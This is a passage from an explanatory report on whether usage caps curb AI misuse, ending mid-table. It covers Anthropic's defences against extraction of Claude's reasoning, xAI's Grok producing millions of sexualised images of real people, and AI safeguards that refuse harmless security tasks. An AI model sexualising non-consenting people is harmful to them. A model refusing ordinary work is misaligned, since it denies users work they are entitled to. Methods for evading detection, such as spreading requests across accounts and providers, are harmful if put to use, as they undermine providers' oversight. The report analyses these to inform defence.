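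### Anthropic's defences against distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic announced better detection of coordinated accounts, stricter verification, information sharing and work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90–99%.

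The methods mostly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation of why distillers want this reasoning: a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

许 describes three layers of defence against extracting Claude's reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Anthropic's newer models, which closes off one way of doing it. A two-stage classifier then blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

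That charge makes repeated attempts more expensive. If an attempt costs one cent and one in 100 succeeds, each success costs $1 when the misuser pays for every attempt, but only one cent when blocked requests are free. Anthropic applies the charge only where a safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a legitimate customer can still pay for a request and get no answer. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that sends a million requests a month would pay for up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests.

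Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. If the cap is 1,000 requests and resets daily, an operator could still use a full day's allowance in two hours, but would get 1,000 requests from the account instead of the 5,000 possible over the five-day account life assumed above.

The 90–99% figure comes from Anthropic, which can count only the distillation it recognises. The figure also concerns reasoning data, so distillers may still collect Claude's final answers. The tighter limits are one part of a larger system, and no published figure separates their effect from that of the classifiers. Anthropic says it lost meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers who would have used trillions of tokens. A provider short of money would be tempted to let them stay.

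### A quota without a name

A provider can use cryptography to give each person one allowance without learning who they are. *STAR* (2026) describes periodic k-times anonymous authentication, which lets a member use a service up to k times in each period.

The member first gets a credential from an issuer, linked to a secret key on the member's own device. To make a request, the device takes the current period t, a counter cnt and the secret key usk, and computes

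h = PRF(t, cnt ‖ usk), where cnt < K

PRF stands for pseudorandom function. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined together. The device sends the service h and a zero-knowledge proof that the member has a valid credential and that the counter is below K. The proof doesn't reveal the key or the counter.

The service accepts the request if the proof is valid and it hasn't already received h in that period. With K = 100 and a period of one day, the counter can run from 0 to 99. On the 101st request, the device has to reuse a number, so it produces an h that is already on the list, and the service refuses. The next day, t changes and 100 new values of h become available.

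Some designs for anonymous digital cash go further and reveal who overspent. In a simplified version, each use makes the device answer a random number x from the service with

s = u + rx

where u identifies the member and r is a secret number fixed by the counter and the period. One answer reveals nothing about u, because r is unknown. Two answers with the same r give two equations, which the service can solve. If x = 2 gives s = 17 and x = 4 gives s = 27, then r = 5 and u = 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large number, but the principle is the same.

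None of this stops someone from getting two credentials. Each person is meant to get only one personhood credential, so the issuer, instead of the AI provider, has to tell people apart, perhaps with a passport or an eye scan. A corrupt issuer could give thousands of credentials to people who don't exist, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Having several issuers would reduce each one's power, but someone with credentials from five issuers would have five allowances. Refugees and others without documents might not be able to get a credential at all.

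Theft and resale are also hard to prevent. A thief with a copied key can use up the owner's allowance, and the provider can't spot a change in the owner's habits because it doesn't know which requests are the owner's. People could also rent out their credentials. Alibaba's campaign between April and June 2026 averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so with a limit of 100 a day per person, it would have needed credentials from 6,400 people. If each person had charged a hypothetical $1 a day, the rent for the 45-day campaign would have been $288,000.

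The strongest version of this privacy also conflicts with monitoring. If the provider can't tell that two requests came from the same person, it can't notice that they are parts of one harmful task, or easily ban the person who sent them. A compromise would give each person a pseudonym that lasts a month and works with only one provider. The provider could then link that month's requests without knowing the person's name or following them to another service.

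### Operations that use several providers

Even if one company enforces its limit perfectly, an operation can still use other companies' allowances. If it spreads its requests evenly over four providers, each provider also sees only a quarter of them, which makes a pattern harder to recognise. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to models with weaker protection.

Companies already share some information. Anthropic gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. The Frontier Model Forum lists information sharing and early-warning systems among its members' common measures. This sharing can help a company recognise an operation that another has already found, but it doesn't show a person's total use across services.

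Sharing flags also spreads mistakes. If four companies each wrongly flag 0.1% of honest customers, and each acts on the others' flags, an honest customer of all four has about a 0.4% chance of losing access to all of them, assuming the errors are independent. Companies could reduce this risk by treating another company's flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Anonymous credentials could in principle let several providers share one quota without learning the user's name. The providers would have to accept the same credential, agree on an issuer and a limit, and keep a common list of used values of h. They would also have to update that list almost instantly, or someone could use the same allowance at several companies within seconds.

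## What happened when AI companies limited use?

AI companies have limited use many times, but they usually change other things at the same time and rarely publish how much misuse there was before and after. Outsiders then have to separate the limit's effect from the effects of the other changes.

### GPT-3 applications and Bing's turn cap

In June 2020, OpenAI began admitting outside developers from a waiting list to use GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Developers needed approval before releasing an application to the public, and OpenAI gave them quotas that it could raise later. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Someone planning mass spam would have had to get past the review before the quota mattered, so even a low rate of spam in those years would be weak evidence that the quota prevented it.

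On 17 February 2023, ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited it to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its answer. In long conversations the chatbot had produced threats and, in one case, a declaration of love to a journalist. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Four days later it raised the limits to six turns and 60 a day, and it kept raising them over the following months.

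Microsoft was trying to control the model's behaviour rather than its users', and a limit per conversation suited that aim because the strange answers came mostly in long conversations. The limit did little to restrict total use, since a user could still hold ten five-turn conversations a day. The same kind of limit could hinder someone trying to wear down a model's refusals over many turns, because they would have to start again in each new conversation, but four days was hardly long enough to test this.

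### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic's weekly limits of 2025 were more closely linked to misuse. The company said people were sharing accounts and reselling access. Sharing an account isn't necessarily harmful, but resold accounts also go to fraudsters and to people who use a model's outputs to train their own.

A limit over a long period works well for catching shared accounts. A 30-day month contains 144 five-hour periods, and customers sharing an account across several time zones can use all of them, including the many that one person would sleep through. Under Anthropic's guidance of up to 50 sessions a month, such an account would get about a third of what the five-hour limit alone allowed.

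A reseller can make up for a weekly limit by buying more subscriptions, so the limit raises the price of resold access without ending it. The Chinese resale market that Qian described was still operating in May 2026. The weekly limits may have slowed the market's growth, but establishing that would require figures from before and after they took effect.

### Grok made millions of images despite daily limits

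Grok, xAI's chatbot, offers much better evidence because it posted its images in public. Grok replies to people who tag its account on X, the social network xAI owns. In December 2025, xAI let users edit images by tagging it. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the image tools were at first free with daily limits.

Many people used the tools to undress strangers in images. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post. Grok complied with simple requests, so users didn't need any tricks.

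The number of images Grok produced jumped after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The daily average rose 14-fold to about 489,000, and they put the peak at nearly 600,000.

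Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled this up to an estimate of 3,002,712 among roughly 4.6 million (calculation reproduced in The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined a single day and counted 6,700 sexualised images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading websites for such images (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

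| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% (1.8 million) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% (3.0 million) |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85% |

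Sampling error explains little of the spread. CCDH sampled 20,000 images at random, so its 65% figure should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, which is about 30,000 images. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. By the same calculation, the range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Definitions matter more. CCDH's would include Musk's own bikini picture, and none of the four definitions depends on whether the person had agreed. The totals also don't match well. If Oh's 6,700 sexualised images an hour were 85% of Grok's output, Grok was making about 189,000 images a day, well under half the New York Times average. Oh may have chosen a quieter day or missed some posts. Even Oh's count, the lowest, comes to about 161,000 sexualised images a day.

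### How a per-user limit can hold while the total explodes

None of this required anyone to break a daily limit. If person i wants xᵢ images a day and the limit is c, the service makes

total = Σ min(xᵢ, c)

A per-person cap reduces total use only by restricting people who would otherwise exceed it. It doesn't limit the number of users, which is what grows during a craze.

AI Forensics found that 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in its sample, or about 2.4 each over eight days. The sample missed many images, so the true average was probably higher. If each user made two images a day, about 245,000 users could produce 489,000 images in a day. That is about one in 2,000 of the more than 500 million people that AI Forensics says X can reach. A limit of 10 images a day would not have stopped any of them. A limit of one would have halved the total, but most paying or curious users would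 find it too low to be useful for ordinary pictures.

A per-user limit also does not protect an individual victim. If a thousand strangers each request one image of the same woman, they can produce a thousand images of her without anyone exceeding the limit.

X could have limited edits by target instead, as websites limit password guesses on a single account. When someone replies to a woman's photo and asks Grok to change it, X can see who posted the photo. It could cap the number of edits other people request of her photos, or block them all unless she allows them. This limit would miss photos copied from elsewhere and reposted, so it would work best for replies, which made up most of the requests.

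### The paywall and the routes that stayed free

Late on 8 January, X began restricting the image tools to paying subscribers. The next day, Grok showed other users a message inviting them to subscribe. The paywall shut out most users. Subscribers, however, also got higher usage limits for the chatbot for their $8 a month, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

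The subscriber-only limit covered only requests made by tagging Grok in a post. Tech Brew (2026) reported that an editing button on X still worked for everyone and that the separate Grok app stayed free. On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This block applied to all users, including subscribers. X also repeated that only subscribers could create or edit images.

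Neither rule fully worked at first. Matthews (2026), writing in the *Washington Times*, found on the afternoon of 15 January that free users could still edit images with the button. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images there that appeared to show minors.

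### Can anyone isolate the paywall's effect?

The paywall's effect could be isolated only from 9 to 14 January. The evidence suggests a large fall in the number of images. The Associated Press described a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes on the first day. Conger and colleagues charted daily output and wrote that the paywall had significantly reduced it, though their text gives no figure.

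AI Forensics found that verified users, who had the blue checkmark that comes with a subscription, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. As a rough estimate, if subscribers carried on as before and everyone else stopped, output would have fallen by 78%, from about 489,000 images a day to about 108,000, still three times the level before the craze. If 65% of those were sexualised, in line with CCDH's estimate, that would have been some 70,000 a day.

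The 78% is probably too high as an estimate of the harm prevented, because some free users will have subscribed and others will have moved to the routes that stayed open. If a share s of their images came back through new subscriptions and a share m through free routes, the fall would be

0.78 × (1 − s − m)

With s = 5% and m = 40% (invented figures), it would be 43%. The published counts would probably miss the images in m because they cover only what the Grok account posted. Someone using the button or the app gets the image privately and can post it under their own name or send it to the victim's classmates. If users switched to those routes, the count of Grok's posts would fall, which would look like an improvement.

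There is better evidence that the content of the images changed. The share of people shown in minimal attire fell from about half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall alone would have that effect only if subscribers were much less likely than other users to request such images, but the commentator Ashley St Clair, one of the most prominent victims, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

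A more likely cause is that xAI had begun changing Grok's answers before it announced anything. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, reported on 14 January that Grok had been granting image requests less often in recent days, even to subscribers. Sometimes it described a scene instead of drawing it, or made a more generic picture. These changes overlapped with the paywall, so daily counts for the whole period wouldn't isolate the paywall's effect either.

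The paywall was not the only thing that changed. Musk had warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and a craze that began with a joke picture might have faded anyway. X could separate much of the paywall's effect from these other influences by comparing subscribers with free users. A fading craze and stricter answers would affect both groups, but the paywall applied only to free users. A steeper fall among free users, counted across every route, would therefore be a fair measure of what the paywall achieved. Only X has the records needed for this comparison.

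### Did the paywall monetise abuse?

Many critics objected to the paywall regardless of its effect on the numbers. AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the change as an attempt to make money from the wave of abuse. Senator Ron Wyden, quoted by The Record, said the change made some users pay "for the privilege of producing horrific images". The British government said it turned unlawful images into a premium service. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission did not want to see such images whether or not the user had paid.

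This objection is partly moral. A company that sells access to a tool it knows people are using for abuse profits from that abuse, even if there is less of it. It also has less reason to ban an abusive customer who pays than one who doesn't. X announced the block for subscribers within a week despite this incentive, but it was facing investigations in several countries at the time.

The practical argument for the paywall is that payment details make misusers easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that false details and temporary payment methods were easy to get, and that identifying someone afterward did not limit the model itself. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse" but accepted that it might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". It added that traceability was little comfort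 when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

X's $8 subscription fee is a real obstacle for someone acting on a whim, especially a teenager without a card, but people who already subscribe for other reasons pay nothing extra to make an abusive image.

### What 3% in March can and cannot show

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured what Grok produced after both restrictions. Researchers at Delft University of Technology collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

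Researchers used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, to search for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one researcher then checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the figure to 2.94%.

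It is tempting to conclude that the restrictions cut abuse from 65% to 3%, but the two figures measure different things.

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | Image | Conversation in which Grok made an image |
| What counted | Any sexualised image of a person, including one in swimwear | Explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok granted |
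| Who could tag Grok for an image | Everyone, within daily limits | Subscribers |
| Result | 65% | About 3% |

A swimwear picture of an invented woman would count towards the first figure but not the second, so a comparison of the two periods would have to apply one definition to both sets of images. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. Their sample is also an unknown fraction of all conversations, so the 3% share can't show how many such images Grok made.

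The 3% figure may be somewhat low. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could include some that X removed because they were abusive, though even if all of them were removed for that reason, the share would stay below 6%. The automated search may also have missed cases. The researchers checked 100 conversations that the model had flagged and 100 that it had cleared, and the accuracy they report implies about one missed case among the 100 cleared. The model cleared some 47,000 conversations in total, so the same rate would mean about 470 missed cases and a true share of about 4%, although one miss is too few for a reliable estimate.

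The study does establish that the abuse continued after both restrictions. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up slightly more than 6% of conversations with images. If X was enforcing its paywall, these users were paying customers, and neither the fee nor the risk of being traced through their payments deterred them from making the requests in public. Nearly a quarter of the people they targeted seemed to be private individuals, although the model often misjudged who was a public figure.

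The study also suggests that a cap might help with repeat users. Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases, 170 made more than one request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active made about 310 images in total, or about 34 each. At $8 a month, their subscriptions cost at most 29 cents per image over the five weeks, and probably much less, since the sample included only some of their requests.

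If X had blocked each user after one confirmed case, that alone would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 sampled images, or 45%. The true reduction would probably be larger, because someone who made several images may appear only once in a sample. This rule is much stricter than an ordinary usage cap, and X would have to recognise the first abusive image quickly. A general limit of 10 images a day might not have affected even the nine heaviest users, whose sampled cases average about one a day.

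### What company threat reports show

In the cases described above from Anthropic's 2026 misuse reports, the company found suspicious accounts and banned them. No misuser in these cases gave up after reaching a usage cap. The closest example is the stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning, but these apply only after a classifier identifies the accounts.

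The absence of such cases is weak evidence that caps don't work, because threat reports cover only cases that companies investigated. Someone who reaches a cap, gets bored and leaves gives investigators no reason to open a case. If 1,000 people each started a small fraud, a cap led 600 of them to give up, and investigators caught 20 of the rest, the company's report would contain 20 cases, all ending in bans, and would leave out the 600 people the cap stopped.

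The same reports could still help readers judge caps if companies added the share of banned accounts that had reached a usage cap before the ban. If hardly any had, the caps were too loose to affect the misusers whom the company caught. A high share would be harder to interpret, since caps might have been slowing misusers down, or misusers might have been using up one allowance after another. Operations that spread their requests over thousands of accounts would lower the share, because they deliberately keep each account below its cap.

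## What do caps cost honest users, and where do misusers go instead?

A cap stops everyone who reaches it, and most of those people are honest. The misusers among them may take their requests elsewhere, so a provider can inconvenience many customers without preventing much harm.

### Heavy use is ordinary for some people

Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the heaviest 10% of users of Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI agents, accounted for nearly two-thirds of its tokens over four weeks. If their share was exactly two-thirds, the average heavy user consumed 18 times as much as the average of everyone else. Even a cap at five times that lower average would leave heavy users, as a group, with at most 28% of their present use.

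Programmers use so many tokens partly because they run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) measured this at OpenAI, whose staff have no usage caps. The median employee had Codex, the company's agent tool, running for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the agents' combined running time was about 71 hours a day. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual customers used Codex in a four-week period, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens for all individual customers. A cap set for people who chat would therefore be far too low for people who use agents.

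Heavy use also occurs outside programming. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. A fifth of its 2,635 users, 527 people, made 59% of the requests. An average request took about 1.2 million tokens, enough for 4,000 fraudulent messages of 300 tokens each. Of these heavy users, 64 used the tool on only one day. Their activity looks much like that of a throwaway account, and a daily cap would restrict them more than a monthly one.

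Security testers may need more tokens than an attacker. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 20 penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses, had access to an AI model. Two of them used about 500 million tokens each. AISI has allowed at most about 100 million for one attempt at its simulated network attacks, so a cap low enough to interrupt such an attack would have stopped both testers by the time they reached a fifth of their actual use.

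Spending caps have the same problem. SemiAnalysis cites data from customers of Ramp, a business-payments company. Their annual AI spending per employee was about $7,300 at the 90th percentile, or $608 a month, and $136 at the median. A monthly cap would have to be below $168 to prevent even one median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's network. Ramp's customers adopt technology earlier than most companies, so a smaller share of other businesses would exceed such a cap today.

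Request volume also doesn't show a user's intent. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) examined 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users of one service. Most users sent few requests, while a small number sent very many. The researchers suggest that these heavy users may be automated applications, agents, or proxy services that forward other people's requests. A proxy could be an honest business or a reseller supplying distillers, and a provider can't tell which from the number of requests alone.

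In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic estimated that its new weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. If the true figure was close to 5%, one subscriber in 1,000 was a misuser (an invented rate), and every misuser exceeded the limit, then 98% of the people affected would be honest. A looser cap that affected only 1% of subscribers would lower that share to 90%, but it would let more misusers stay under the limit.

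### Lost work and exclusion

Before Anthropic announced those limits, many programmers on its $200-a-month plan lost access after a few requests, with no explanation, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*. An unexpected block can set users back by more than the waiting time, because it may interrupt an agent halfway through a change to a program.

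VentureBeat reported that Anthropic told most subscribers to that plan to expect 24 to 40 hours a week with Opus 4, then its strongest model. Someone running two Opus agents at once could use up a 40-hour allowance in 20 hours. The average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Subscribers could pay to continue, so the limit was hardest on those who couldn't afford to.

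Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) announced a 50% increase in weekly limits from 13 May to 19 July. The company could compare confirmed misuse cases per account before, during and after the promotion to check whether the lower limits had been preventing misuse. If the rate didn't change, the lower limits had probably restricted honest users' work for little or no safety benefit.

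Exclusion is harder to measure than interrupted work. If a provider gives higher caps only to people with a payment card or passport, people with neither are left with the lowest cap. The provider can count those who fail the check but not those who never try. A misuser with neither can buy somebody else's account, so the rule may exclude honest people more reliably than dishonest ones.

Rules about who may use a model can also affect people they don't name. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Anthropic responded by turning the models off for all customers. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts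 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### Obstacles for researchers and defenders

Independent researchers often have to behave like the people a provider wants to stop. To collect Grok's public conversations, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts, because X was more likely to slow or block a single account. They kept to about 3,000 requests a day in total, but a system that looks for coordinated accounts could reasonably have flagged them.

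Testing a safeguard can also take more attempts than defeating it. If a model answers one harmful request in 1,000, a misuser has an even chance of success after 693 independent attempts. A researcher who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 2,995 refusals in a row, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. At 100 attempts a day, that takes the researcher about a month, compared with about a week for the misuser. The researcher risks a ban for sending thousands of harmful requests.

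VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for protection for such research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes a legal protection that shields researchers from lawsuits and a technical one that shields them from account suspensions and rate limits. It argues that legal protection alone isn't enough, since researchers who aren't sued may still lose their accounts.

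Defenders, too, may need to use a model more than attackers do, because they have to find as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker may need only one. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in Firefox 150. If a cap had cut the search to a tenth and Mozilla had found only a tenth of the flaws, 244 would have remained. The real loss might be smaller, since a search may find the easiest flaws first, and an attacker with the same model and cap would probably find many of the same ones.

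Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that roughly 100 security professionals signed a letter objecting to the June order, which they argued took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stan names GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as filling the gap. The letter is evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but not of how many attacks succeeded while the models were unavailable. The order also blocked the models completely, so an ordinary cap would harm defenders less.

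Even a cap that applies only to suspicious requests can burden defenders if the classifier is too sensitive. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused tasks as harmless as reading a blog post (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that just asking for secure code triggered the safeguards and switched him to an older model. Under a separate cap on flagged requests, ordinary security work like this would use up the allowance.

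Better classifiers can reduce this burden on honest users. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that the company considers its safeguards as strong as before. If that is right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

### Should some users be exempt?

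The obvious remedy is to keep strict limits for most people and exempt those who can show a legitimate need. A security company could then scan its customers' systems all day, while a new account would stay under a low cap. Vetted access already works this way for some sensitive tasks, although it mainly determines which requests the model will answer, not how many.

But exemptions attract fraud because they make an account more valuable. In the earlier example, an account allowed 1,000 requests a day for five days, and a false identity had to cost $7.50 to stop the mortgage spammer. An exempt account with 100 times the allowance would have to cost $750. The provider would also expect heavy use from it and might take longer to notice abuse, and if the account lasted 50 days, it would have to cost $7,500. Vetting must therefore multiply the cost of a false account by at least as much as the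 exemption multiplies the total requests a misuser can get from it.

Fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's special routes for groups such as security researchers and startups, but this is more a reason to narrow such exemptions than to abolish them. A security tester's extra allowance could apply only to systems whose owners have agreed to the test, which would make the account much less useful to a spammer. That allowance would not help an independent researcher examining a company without its permission.

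The legal safe harbor is less attractive to fraudsters because it gives nobody extra usage in advance. It would protect researchers only if they followed the company's disclosure policy and could later justify their work in court. Technical protection is harder to design because the provider must decide whose account to leave open before it knows what that person will do. A company choosing alone could also favor researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, so an outside body might be a better judge.

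### What crime research found about displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in the physical world. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Like usage caps, situational prevention changes the circumstances of an offense, for example with better locks or lighting, instead of trying to reform offenders.

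The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the target area. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that the 26% is the share of checks with evidence "consistent with" any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of amounts, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. A later review of 43 studies in larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found displacement uncommon.

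These results suggest that not every blocked misuser goes elsewhere. But they may understate displacement, because researchers can miss the crimes that offenders might switch to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example.

The Center identifies three factors that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with an alternative, and opportunities nearby. When a local supermarket improves its security, a career criminal may well travel to a distant one, but a casual shoplifter is unlikely to. A fraudster can paste the same request into another chatbot within a minute, so displacement should be more common for AI misuse than for shoplifting, at least when another tool does the job equally well.

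### Sexual images after a law and a shutdown

Forums for sharing sexual images made without consent are a difficult test of restrictions. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for them, closed after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on 4chan and two unnamed websites.

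They used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the two events. For each forum section with AI-generated or faked images, they combined other pornography sections of the same website into a weighted average that closely matched the section's activity before the events. They then measured the gap between the section's activity and that average over the next 23 weeks.

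| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |

Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual image of someone, often a classmate, coworker or partner.

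Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of declining. Their data are stronger evidence that it didn't decline than that it moved. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The gap on Website A alone was more than five times that, so former MrDeepfakes users probably don't explain all of it, although MrDeepfakes may have been busier in the months before it closed. Better image tools could also have increased activity in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. On Website A, the rise began in March, before either event, perhaps because users anticipated the law or because a British deadline for websites fell that month.

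The study also covered a period before the full law took effect. The duty to remove reported images began only in May 2026, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of removals on the forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that users knew the law targeted platforms and people who share images, which left those who teach or request free to continue. The evidence therefore shows that a new law with little visible enforcement did not deter committed users, but not how they would respond to a cap on their tools.

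People who make sexual deepfakes would have many alternatives if a cap stopped them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes 11 categories of technology that support this abuse, from training datasets to payment processors. People have adapted open-weight image models into tens of thousands of variants for making such images. "Nudifier" apps require no technical skill and produce a result within minutes. When Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers in 2018, many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes.

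Casual users may be easier to stop. Fontana and colleagues note that with older tools, a person had to find one, upload a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. Grok reduced these steps to one public reply. Some people who would type that reply as a joke would probably not search for a nudifier app if Grok refused or asked for payment, though nobody has measured how many.

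### When a restriction still leaves a gain

A restriction can be worthwhile even when most misusers move. If a share d of the misusers it stops go elsewhere, and each then does h times as much harm as before, the restriction reduces the harm those people do by

1 − dh

If a cap drives 60% of misusers to a tool that lets them do half as much harm, and the rest stop, harm falls by 70%. If everyone moves to an equally good tool, harm doesn't fall at all. Harm can rise when misusers move from a provider that monitors them to a private model that nobody monitors. If 90% move and do 1.2 times as much harm there, and the rest stop, total harm rises by 8%.

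h is lower when the substitute is weaker, costs more or takes more skill. Skill still matters in hacking. Two penetration testers used the same model and about 500 million tokens each, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third tester scored 126 with 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens. This suggests that extra computation can replace some human work, so a cap may restrict an unskilled attacker more than a skilled one. However, three testers are too few to confirm this, and a cheap open-weight model would let the unskilled attacker buy the extra computation elsewhere.

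An open-weight substitute may also arrive too late to do as much damage. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. When attackers get an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview, Mozilla's 271 repairs will still protect people who have installed the update. But the benefit depends on defenders having better access than attackers in the meantime, which a uniform cap doesn't give them.

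The gain therefore varies by type of misuse. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, since nobody has measured d and h for AI misuse.

| Misuse | Likely substitute | Gain if one provider restricts it now |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced hacking that only the newest models can do | Rival hosted models, or open-weight models some months later | Substantial but temporary, if rivals also restrict it |
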